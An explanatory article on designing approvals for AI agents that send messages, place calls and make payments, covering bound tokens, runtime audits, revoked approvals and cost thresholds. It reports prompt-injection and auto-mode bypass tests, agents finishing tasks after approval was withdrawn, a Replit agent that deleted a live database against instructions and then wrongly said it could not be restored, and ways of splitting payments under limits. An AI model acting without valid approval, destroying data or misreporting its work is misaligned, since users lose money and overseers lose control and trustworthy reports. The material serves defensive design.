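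Later results are also mixed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got harmful code past auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first called this prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the agent had not followed any planted instruction. The July tests therefore didn't cover this kind of attack. In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the checker blocked the agent from doing so. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running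 unattended agents in an isolated environment with limited internet access and no passwords they could read.

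## Is the approved action the one that is carried out?

Even if the approval card is accurate and the user reads it, recognizes the payment and approves 240 dollars to Dana Ruiz, the payment can still go wrong. The software might apply the approval to a different payment, accept it twice, or act on it after the user has withdrawn it.

### Tying the approval to one payment

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built uses effect-bound approvals, each tied by its digest to one exact payment. With invented and shortened digests, the check works like this:

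| What the agent asks the bank to run | Digest | Does the approval fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 240.00 USD to dana.ruiz, the approved payment | 7c1e | Yes |
| 2,400.00 USD to dana.ruiz | b40a | No |
| 240.00 USD to dana.kessler | 19f3 | No |
| 240.00 USD to dana.ruiz, a second time | 7c1e | Yes, unless something else stops it |

The digest can't stop the repeat in the last row, so the gateway also marks each approval as used. An expiry time is useful too, so that an unused approval from March can't release a payment in June.

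The amounts 240, 240.0 and 240.00 are equal, but they give different digests unless software first converts them to one form. Kodathala and colleagues found this weakness in a Microsoft toolkit that otherwise resisted their attacks better than the other outside designs they tested. Three of five sample decimals would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. Such a mismatch would block an approved payment rather than release a wrong one.

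### One decision, two tokens

Many systems turn an approval into a token, a piece of data that allows one action, and reject any token that has already been used. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* why this may not prevent a second payment. In their example, a user confirms a $500 transfer. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the message reporting the success is lost. The agent can't tell whether the money was sent, so it asks again. If the system tracks only which tokens have been used, it can issue a new one, accept it and send another $500, although the user approved only one transfer.

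Xu and colleagues tested how often agents propose the same action again when its outcome is uncertain. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, for 10,152 runs in all, and the agents repeated the proposal in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run had an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Proposing the action again is reasonable when a payment may have failed, so the system that issues tokens has to detect the repeat.

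The remedy is a lasting record for each decision, not just for each token. It contains the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may run. For the payment to Dana, it would work like this:

1. The user confirms, and the system creates a record that allows one payment. If the agent asks again, the system returns the same record.
2. Before sending the payment, a program marks that one use as taken. Only one program can do this, even if several try at once.
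3. The program sends the payment with a key that belongs to that use.
4. If no reply arrives, it sends the payment again with the same key. If the bank has already paid, it recognises the key and returns the earlier result.

At the last step, the bank has to ignore any request whose key it has already received, or the action may be carried out twice. In 12,000 tests with forced crashes and restarts, Xu and colleagues found duplicate effects only when the receiving service did not do this.

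The system also has to recognise the same action in different wording. In a test on 648 pairs of calls, using standard forms written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls treated as new from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never gave two different actions the same form.

The user can also cause a duplicate payment. If a second approval card appears after a lost reply, the user may assume that the first payment failed and approve again. The system then has two confirmations, as it would if the user owed Dana another 240 dollars. Xu and colleagues therefore require that a retry reuse the original confirmation.

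*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system, in which an approval is used up as soon as an attempt begins, even if the program then crashes. This prevents a duplicate payment, but somebody has to find out whether Dana received the money, and a new attempt needs a new approval.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues examined how approvals work in ten agent runtimes, the software that developers use to run agents. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They could measure whether the approved action was the one that ran in eight approval mechanisms:

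| Result | Approval mechanisms | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Three passed | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, the MCP kit | Nobody could change the action after approval |
| One passed partly | Google ADK | It rejected mismatched confirmations, but someone who could edit its stored sessions could change the action |
| Four failed | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's tool-call approval | Someone who could resume the run, or another part of the program, could change the action |

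A person or program would need some access to the paused run to exploit a failure here and redirect a payment. But an agent often runs in the same program as its approval step, so a compromised agent may have that access.

The MCP kit passed because the tool's server keeps the action's details where nobody resuming the run can change them. But the kit sent users the same question for payments of 10 and 10,000, so a pass doesn't show that the question told users what they were approving.

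Five mechanisms enforced single use less strictly than they appeared to. Each kept its record of used approvals only in the saved state of the current run, so an approval could release the action again if software restored an earlier state. The two mechanisms that passed this test required a new approval every time.

Kodathala and colleagues found, from reading the software's interfaces rather than testing it, that none of the runtimes produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. Most stored only an unsigned note that someone had approved, so a customer who disputed a payment would have to trust the operator's own database.

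Earlier research found that Agno allowed changes after approval in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found the same problem in version 3.1.3, although that version stopped simple reuse of an approval.

The audit describes what developers get by default, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps. It did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

### The exact command and an extra file

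An approval can fail even when the approved action runs once, exactly as written. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives a programming example that involves no attacker. A developer approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves selected changes to the project's history. The project has a script that runs before every commit and selects all changed files. When the agent runs the command, the commit also saves a file of scratch notes that the developer had not selected.

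Wang ran this task 20 times in Claude Code, with a preset rule in place of the developer's click. The commit included the notes in 9 runs (45%). In ten others, the agent tried a narrower commit, such as one limited to the file it had worked on, and Claude Code blocked it because the command didn't match the approved text. In the remaining run, the agent did not try to commit.

Every successful commit therefore included the extra file, and the exact-match check blocked only the more careful commands. The 45% is how often the agent used the approved wording, not how often the script added the file.

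Wang then designed a keyed token, a code that software computes with a secret key from seven details: the user, the agent, the session, the tool, its arguments, the permitted scope and the expiry time. Before each tool call, a separate program recomputes the code and refuses the call if it doesn't match. Wang replayed the recorded runs through this check:

| What happened | Without the token | With the token |
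|---|---|---|
| The approved commit included the extra file | 45% | 40% |
| An approved test command read a file that the approval did not mention | 100% | 100% |
| A second agent used the first agent's approval | 95% | 0% |
| A later session used an earlier session's approval | 100% | 0% |

The drop from 45% to 40% comes from a single run and is not statistically significant. In that run, the agent added a harmless status command after the approved one, so the token's stricter matching rejected the combination.

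The token stopped other agents from reusing an approval, but whether such reuse is wrong depends on what the user meant. Someone who tells an agent to delegate a job may expect the approval to pass to the other agent. Wang set the rule in advance without asking users. The result for sessions is also limited, because Wang used an invented identifier for the earlier session instead of recording a real approval in one session and its reuse in another.

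Six further live runs, three for each kind of reuse, gave the same result. The check refused every attempt, but none of the agents then completed its task. The study used one product and one model, in projects that Wang built to contain these problems, so it doesn't show how common they are.

### Why the command is not enough

What a command does depends on the computer where it runs as well as on its text. In simplified form:

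```
token  = H(key, user, agent, session, tool, command, scope, expiry)
effect = E(command, state of the computer)
```

If two projects are identical except that only one has the script, the same approval gives the same token in both, but the effects differ. A longer digest or a better-protected key would not help, because the token contains no information about the script.

Comparing the computer's state at approval with its state at execution would not have helped either, because the script was present at both times. Wang concludes that software would have to work out what the command will do before asking the user to approve it. Wang did not attempt this and calls it an open problem.

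Zhang and colleagues instead check the result before it becomes permanent. In their example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes that change, but one of its automatic rules also creates a notification that nobody approved. Their system holds both changes, finds that the notification is not on the approved list, and cancels both.

They tested this on three database tasks. A check that read only the command caught all nine unapproved changes visible in the command. It caught none of the 27 wrong results caused by the database's automatic rules, while the comparison of results caught them all. On twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, the comparison rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 36 correct runs.

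This works only if someone can specify in advance exactly what should change, and the researchers wrote those specifications themselves. It works best with a database that can hold a change before making it final. With many outside services, software can only restrict the request beforehand and inspect the result afterwards, and it can't take back a message that someone has already read.

The effects of messages and payments are easier to list than those of a shell command. A bank transfer moves a stated amount to a stated account, so a digest of the call covers most of what the user cares about if the call also includes the currency, any fee and whether the payment repeats. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments.

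The action carried out can still differ from the one approved when a call refers to something that can change. A group address may reach three people today and thirty tomorrow, and a file's contents can change while its name stays the same. Software can prevent this by listing the group's members and including the file's contents in the digest. Even then, the user may not realise that the file contains data they wanted to keep private, because each step that produced it looked acceptable, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues.

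### When the approval goes out of date

Suppose the user approves the payment to Dana Ruiz at noon, and the bank is due to send it at six. At three, Ruiz says that someone else has already paid, and the user withdraws the approval. The payment's details haven't changed, so the digest still matches.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security notices about since-fixed approval failures in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent ran, for example because the display left out part of a command. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the content of an approved script. Thirteen of the notices concerned OpenClaw, so the split may not hold for other products.

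An agent can sometimes notice such a change itself. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task anyway, without valid approval:

| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool for checking the status |
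|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of its runs. A notice worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less, because only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used it after the change. The first column partly reflects changes that the agents could not have discovered. But even when they could have discovered the change with their ordinary tools, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of 14 runs and Sonnet in 9.

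An approval can lapse after the agent last checks it, so even a careful agent can act too late. In LangChain, a widely used kit for building agents, the agent proposes an action, the user approves it, and the software runs it without checking again. In one set of tests, 28 changes went through after the conditions of their approval had changed, and the model had no turn in which to stop them. In matched runs, a check at the moment of execution blocked all 28.

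If that check is a separate step, the approval can still end in the short time between the check and the action. The bank could check the approval just before six, learn a moment later that it had been withdrawn and still send the money. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a separate check stopped actions whose approval had already ended, but not those whose approval ended between the check and the action. The service that makes the change should therefore check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step.

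The check must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose the user approves 240 dollars for Ruiz based on the original restaurant bill. The restaurant corrects the bill, and the user approves the same payment again but then withdraws the second approval. This leaves an active approval for the old bill and a withdrawn one for the current bill. Software that checked separately for an active approval and an approval for the current bill could find both and send the money without valid permission. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this failure only in constructed cases.

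Checking the approval and making the payment in one indivisible step is harder when one company records approvals and another moves the money. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact payment, which the bank uses up as it pays. But withdrawing the approval may have no effect until the reservation expires. If the reservation lasts for a time *τ* and each company's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the payment can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation begins. If the reservation lasts only a few seconds, the user has little time to change their mind before it expires, so a withdrawal is less likely to come too late, but a slow connection could make a legitimate payment fail.

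*HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between agent providers, also separates permission from sending. Each approval allows one attempt. Just before sending the request, software rechecks the approval and permanently marks it as used, so a delayed copy of the program can't send the same request later.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of what the approver saw. The system stores this with the exact item approved, the version of the rules in force and the steps the agent took. A separate program compares the stored record with the pending action, and any later edit to the item voids the approval. As with the gateway, only that program holds the credentials for the action.

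The system uses the version of the rules in force when the task begins, so it may miss a rule that becomes stricter while the task is running. A check against the current rules would catch the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on made-up plans and records of past decisions, not in live use.

Those records are also a reason for caution about reusing an old approval instead of seeking a new one. People had reviewed 236,532 machine translations, and for 16.8% of them, software could have reused an earlier decision about the same source text. In about a third of those cases, the reviewer's decision differed from the earlier one.

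## Which messages, calls and payments need the exact step

Even an approval that covers exactly one payment takes a few seconds of the user's attention. Most people would gladly take that time before a transfer of their savings, but few would want to do so for every "running late" message. A rough calculation helps with the cases in between.

### What a question costs and saves

Suppose a proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action causes a loss *L* that the user can't undo. If the agent simply acts, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks first, the approver catches a share *d* of the wrong actions, but the question costs *c* in time and annoyance. The expected cost is then *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is worthwhile when

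```
p × d × L > c,    which means    L > c / (p × d)
```

For illustration, let *p* be 1 in 1,000 and *c* be 10 cents. The people in Yan's study took about eight seconds per decision, which comes to 10 cents for someone who values their time at $45 an hour. The result depends heavily on how well the approver checks, and on whether a permission checker has already removed some of the wrong actions:

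| Situation | Wrong actions reaching the approver | Share the approver catches | Ask if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker, approver like Anthropic's paid testers | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | about $740 |
| No checker, attentive approver | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | $125 |
| Checker that catches 89%, attentive approver | 1 in 9,000 | 80% | about $1,130 |
| The same checker, approver who catches 6 of the 116 it misses | 1 in 9,000 | 5% | about $17,500 |

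The 80% figure is an assumption about rare, well-designed approval cards. If the figure were 59.6%, as Yan measured, the threshold without a checker would be about $170.

The last row supports leaving people out of most decisions, because an approver who overlooks the same things as the checker adds very little. But the 89% comes from plainly dangerous commands. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's checker on requests with unstated limits, it missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions. When a checker misses that many, it is worth asking an attentive approver about any loss above roughly $230. The user also has information the checker lacks, so the two should share fewer mistakes.

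The probability *p* can vary far more than the other terms. If the address book holds two Danas and both are equally likely to be the right one, *p* is one half and the threshold falls to 25 cents, so the agent should ask which Dana is meant before paying even for a coffee.

When a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask a question, which is different from asking for approval. Mobilerun, whose assistant can set up phones in the cloud, documents the two separately. The assistant asks a question when a step is ambiguous, for example when two accounts match the request. For certain sensitive actions, it always shows an approval card, however the user phrased the request. If the payee is unclear, "Kessler or Ruiz?" is a better safeguard than "Pay Dana Kessler?" because the user can't answer it with an automatic yes.

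### What the formula leaves out

Yan's participants refused 6% of the actions their tasks required. If each such refusal causes a dollar's worth of trouble, a question costs about 16 cents instead of 10, and the attentive approver's threshold rises from $125 to $200.

Each question may also make the next one less effective. Suppose answering ten questions about small payments lowers the share of errors a user catches from 80% to 70%, and a $5,000 payment comes next. With *p* still at 1 in 1,000, the drop adds 50 cents to the expected loss on that payment, or 5 cents per earlier question. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents, warns that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping and recommends pausing only where a person's judgment could change the outcome.

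Some of the loss falls on people who never chose to use an agent. If the agent sends Dana's medical news to the wrong person, Dana suffers most of the harm. Fortune (2026) reports a related warning from the privacy company Proton about a ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages. The plugin can read messages that its users receive from people who don't use ChatGPT. *L* should include losses to everyone, but users who choose their own settings are likely to think mainly of their own losses.

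The formula also assumes that errors are accidental. If payments need approval only above $125, an attacker can make a series of $124 payments. When approval is required, the attacker can pick a payee name that the user is unlikely to question. An average error rate from ordinary use is therefore little help in estimating losses from an attack. The user needs a cap on the total paid without approval, so that the loss is limited even if every payment is fraudulent.

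### Messages

The harm from a misdirected message can seldom be measured in money. It is close to zero for "running late" and could be very large for a diagnosis or a resignation letter. Software can't judge the harm, but it can check useful signs, such as whether the user has written to the recipient before, how many people will receive the message and whether it has an attachment.

Recognising private content usually takes a model, and using one is reasonable if it can only add a question for the user. The user is then no worse off than without the model if it misses something private, and loses a few seconds if it raises a false alarm.

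OpenAI's products often ask before sending. By default, the Apple Messages plugin sends a message only after the user has approved its text and recipients, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). The user can allow a single message or all future messages to that chat. OpenAI warns against allowing all future messages, according to MacRumors (2026). With that setting on, a planted instruction could make the agent send a friend private information from another conversation.

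For other connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing, including reading |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read, and make changes that count as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports |

The company's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email or message, making a purchase, deleting data and changing security settings. Under the third setting, ChatGPT may ask about such an action or refuse it. Some personal accounts offer "Always allow" for a connected app, but not for actions that need additional safety review. These rules leave room for judgment about risk, so users can't always predict whether a particular message will produce a prompt.

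The same question arises with OpenAI's dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set custom rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts.

Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the sign-in once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. With the password manager 1Password, the model doesn't receive the password. This protects the password well, but the approval covers the session rather than any particular message. If the dot writes to someone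 through the site, the user depends on the later checks to treat the message as sensitive.

Businesses can set tighter limits. OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies build for their staff, need human approval by default to change something in another app. The person who builds an agent can change that default. Builders and administrators can also restrict the values an agent may use, which could, for example, keep its emails within the company.

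OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, leaves more of the decision to the model. Its *BlueBubbles removal and the imsg iMessage path* and the related documentation describe lists of people who may send the agent messages. These lists control who can instruct the agent, not whom it may write to. By default, the agent automatically posts its reply when someone addresses it in a group chat. In chats where it listens without being addressed, the recommended setting keeps its text private unless it calls a messaging tool. This prevents stray text from reaching the group, but the model still decides when to post.

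### Calls

Products that make calls have different safeguards, partly because they call different people. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse calls only US businesses, such as restaurants and insurers. SpaceX's Grok Bot also calls individuals who have agreed to receive its calls. Google's Call for Me shows the user a live transcript and lets them take over the call.

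CALL-E is a service that makes phone calls for agents such as Muse and OpenClaw. CALL-E's maker, AI Rudder, says that every call waits until the user approves its exact plan, in a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz as *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026).

The plan for a phone call can specify the number and the purpose, but not how the conversation will go. AI Rudder's chief executive, Teng Ren, describes a restaurant host who says "Tuesday at… let me check", and an agent that interrupts and accepts a time the host never offered. A user could have approved that call carefully and still ended up with the wrong booking.

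Withholding information from an agent gives firmer protection than telling it what not to say. An agent that doesn't have the user's card number can't read it out. The approval card for a call should therefore list what the agent will know as well as whom it will ring. It should also state what the agent may agree to, such as a table for four between seven and eight with no deposit. Software can't enforce these terms during the call, but the user can check the transcript against them afterwards and ring back to correct a booking.

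Users may want to approve a call by voice while driving or cooking. Amazon's Alexa offers a precedent, since it has long let owners require a four-digit spoken code before a purchase. The need for a code became obvious in January 2017, when a San Diego television presenter repeated a story about a child ordering a dollhouse through Alexa, and viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order one. A code prevents orders triggered by a broadcast like that, but it protects much less against a teenager who has heard a parent say it, because the same four digits work next time.

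When a user speaks a confirmation code aloud, the agent's microphone picks it up, so the digits may end up in a transcript that the agent can read. If the user is on a call, the person at the other end hears the code too. A button on the user's phone avoids both problems. If the user can't touch the phone, the software could show or speak a one-time code that works only for the action being approved, so it would be useless to anyone who overheard it.

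### Money

For a payment, *L* is the user's expected loss after any refund. Suppose an agent buys the wrong thing for $240 by card, and the chance of a full refund is nine in ten. The expected loss is $24, well below the $125 threshold. If the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered, the chance of a refund might be only one in two, which would raise the expected loss to $120. An instant transfer of $240 to the wrong person could cost the user nearly all of it, so the agent should ask.

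By this calculation, ChatGPT Wallet is stricter than it needs to be for a small returnable purchase. Requiring approval for every order makes more sense when the product is new and nobody knows how often its agents make errors, since the threshold falls as the error rate *p* rises. At an error rate of 1 in 100, asking an attentive approver would be worthwhile for any loss above $12.50.

Cryptocurrency is the hardest case because once the network has confirmed an ordinary Bitcoin payment, no bank or card company can reverse it, and only the recipient can send the money back. The approver is also more likely to miss a wrong address, since an address is a long string of letters and digits and many people compare only its beginning and end. Scammers exploit this by creating an address that resembles one the victim uses, then sending a tiny payment from it so that it appears in the victim's history.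 An agent that copies the address from a recent transaction could pick the scammer's.

Bank customers in AlZomai and colleagues' study caught 39% of wrong account numbers when one digit had changed. An approver who catches wrong addresses at that rate is worth asking about losses above roughly $260, twice the threshold for the attentive approver. The better response to missed errors is to make the card easier to check. Software can compare the whole address with those the user has paid before and show a saved name or the warning "never paid". For a new address, the agent can first send a small test payment and wait until the recipient tells the user it arrived.

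### Triggers for the exact step

An agent could normally rely on intent detection and switch to exact approval when there is a sign that *p* or *L* is higher than usual.

Ordinary software should identify the messages, calls and payments that need the exact step. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, but allows a model to contribute if fixed rules recheck the result. One simple way to do this is to let the model add an approval requirement but never remove one.

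The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built has these triggers, among others:

- **A first-time recipient.** The check covers every recipient, including anyone on blind copy.
- **An amount above a set limit.**
- **A destructive action**, such as a deletion.
- **A running total**, by default five actions or $200 in ten minutes.

The gateway can also ask for confirmation when the agent acts on its own initiative, but the researchers don't count this as a defence because the gateway relies solely on the agent to report who started the action.

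Suppose the user has paid Dana Ruiz before, and the amount limit is $125. A compromised agent might try the following:

| Time | Proposed payment | Already sent in the last ten minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $150 to Dana Ruiz | $0 | Ask, over $125; the user refuses |
| 12:02 | $90 to Dana Ruiz | $0 | Runs |
| 12:04 | $90 to Dana Ruiz | $90 | Runs |
| 12:06 | $90 to Dana Ruiz | $180 | Ask, total would be $270 |
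| 12:07 | $15 to a stranger | $180 | Ask, first-time recipient |

The running total caught the third small payment, but only after $180 had gone out. A patient attacker could get an agent to send nearly $1,200 an hour to a payee the user already knows by staying just under $200 in every ten minutes. A daily or monthly limit would cap that loss.

Even a known recipient may be the wrong one, since the user may have paid both Danas before. An agent under an attacker's control might also send a stranger a harmless message so that a later payment doesn't look like the first contact. The software can prevent this by keeping separate lists for messages and payments, and by adding a payee only after the user has approved a payment to them. It should treat a familiar supplier with a new account number as a new payee, because the account number is often the only thing a forged invoice changes.

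The total covers every kind of action except reading, so a user who tells the agent to invite twelve friends to a party would soon see a prompt. One card listing all twelve names and the invitation would be better than several cards.

The command itself has to determine whether an action is treated as destructive, because an agent's own account can be badly wrong. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, describes an incident on the programming platform Replit in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told an agent to leave the code alone, but it ran a command that erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

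The lecture sorts actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them. Reading needs no approval, sending an email needs exact approval, and deleting data needs either approval from two people or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a later review. Requiring two people would be excessive for most personal errands, but a couple might well want it for transfers from their joint savings.

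Standing permissions should follow the same order. AWS recommends tying each one to a particular command or resource, and either excluding riskier actions or asking the user to renew the permission regularly. It advises against any permission that covers a whole type of action without limits. "Always allow emails" would be such a permission, while "allow replies to the building manager about the broken lift" is narrower. Software could enforce the limit on who receives the replies, but a model would have to judge whether each one is about the lift.

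### Delays, drafts and undo

Sometimes the agent can avoid asking by making the action easier to stop or reverse. Shape of AI, a design guide, recommends strong confirmation for irreversible actions. For actions that are easy to undo, it recommends lighter checks or a check afterwards.

A delay takes no attention unless something is wrong. The software tells the user that a payment will leave in an hour and offers a button to stop it. Many users will ignore the notice, so suppose they stop only 10% of wrong payments this way, and waiting costs them a tenth of a cent. If *h* is the share they stop and *w* is the cost of waiting, a delay is better than nothing when

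```
L > w / (p × h) = 0.001 / (0.001 × 0.10) = $10
```

Asking an attentive approver becomes better than the delay at about $140. Between those two figures, a delay is the best choice. The numbers would be different for a "running late" message, which is useless an hour later. They also hold only if the agent can't shorten the wait or hide the notice, so software outside the agent has to control both.

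Delaying a message is safer than recalling it, because nobody else can read it during the delay. OpenClaw also needs an extra component to unsend an iMessage, so a user should check that unsending works before relying on it.

Drafts work well for important emails. The agent writes the text and fills in the recipients, and the user reads the draft in their usual mail program and presses Send. This is an exact approval because the mail program sends what it shows. It adds little work for a user who would have edited the text anyway. The agent must not have permission to send, because it could then send an email without the user's approval.

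For purchases, the equivalents are a filled basket, a refundable fare or a hotel room with free cancellation. But an agent shouldn't spend much of the user's money to keep a choice reversible. Paying $30 more for a refundable ticket makes little sense if the user is holding their phone and could approve the cheaper one in ten seconds.

### When nobody answers

Always-on agents will often need an approval while the user is asleep or in a meeting. The UT Austin lecture gives the rule that silence never counts as permission. The agent should stop and leave the user a short note saying why it stopped, what it found and what it proposes to do next.

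AWS suggests setting a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the software defaults to a safe result, usually blocking the action. A company can find another reviewer more easily than an individual can, although a user could name a partner to approve household bills.

Blocking a payment can cost more than the risk of making it without confirmation. Suppose an $80 bill is due at midnight with a $30 late fee, and the user doesn't answer. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, paying carries an expected loss of 8 cents, while waiting costs $30. The agent still shouldn't be allowed to make this calculation at 11:55, because an attacker could invent a deadline to get a payment through. For a regular bill, the user can approve the payee and a maximum amount in advance, as with a mandate. For an unexpected bill, the agent should ask as soon as it arrives.

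During a phone call, an agent can't wait long for the user's approval. If a restaurant asks for a deposit the user hasn't approved, the agent can say it will call back. The user may lose the table, but that is usually a smaller loss than paying a deposit for the wrong evening.

When a user returns to an old request, the software should rebuild the approval card from current information, because a fare quoted at 11 pm may have changed by morning. Once the user approves, the approval should also expire quickly, and the lecture's example allows 15 minutes. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built permits at most three pending approvals per user across all sessions, so an agent working overnight can't leave the user dozens of cards to review.

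### Actions and checks

The divisions below are based on judgment, and no study has tested them as a set. They assume an attentive approver and use the $125 threshold, which a user with a less reliable agent should lower. Before sending the $240 to Dana, the agent would need to ask which Dana the user means and then, if the money goes by instant transfer, get an exact approval. The user can do both on one card by choosing between the two names shown beside the amount.

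| Action | Check | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anything where the request fits two people or things | A question that names both, then the check for that action | Wait |
| Routine message to someone the user often writes to | Intent detection, with a short delay if it isn't urgent | Send |
| Message to a new recipient or a large group, or with private content | Exact approval of the text and every recipient | Keep as a draft |
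| Call to a business just to ask for information | Intent detection, with card and account details withheld from the agent | Call |
| Call that makes a commitment or discloses something private, or any call to an individual | Exact approval of the number, purpose and limits | Don't call |
| Card purchase with a likely loss below $125 | Limits approved in advance, with a running total | Buy within the limits |
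| Card purchase with a larger likely loss | Exact approval of the order and total | Leave in the basket |
| Instant transfer below $125 to an account the user has paid before | Limits approved in advance, with a running total | Pay within the limits |
| Instant transfer of a larger amount or to a new account | Exact approval, with the payee's surname or the amount typed in | Don't pay |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Exact approval every time, and a test payment first if the address is new | Don't pay |
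| Deleting emails or files | Move to the trash on intent detection; exact approval to empty it | Leave in the trash |
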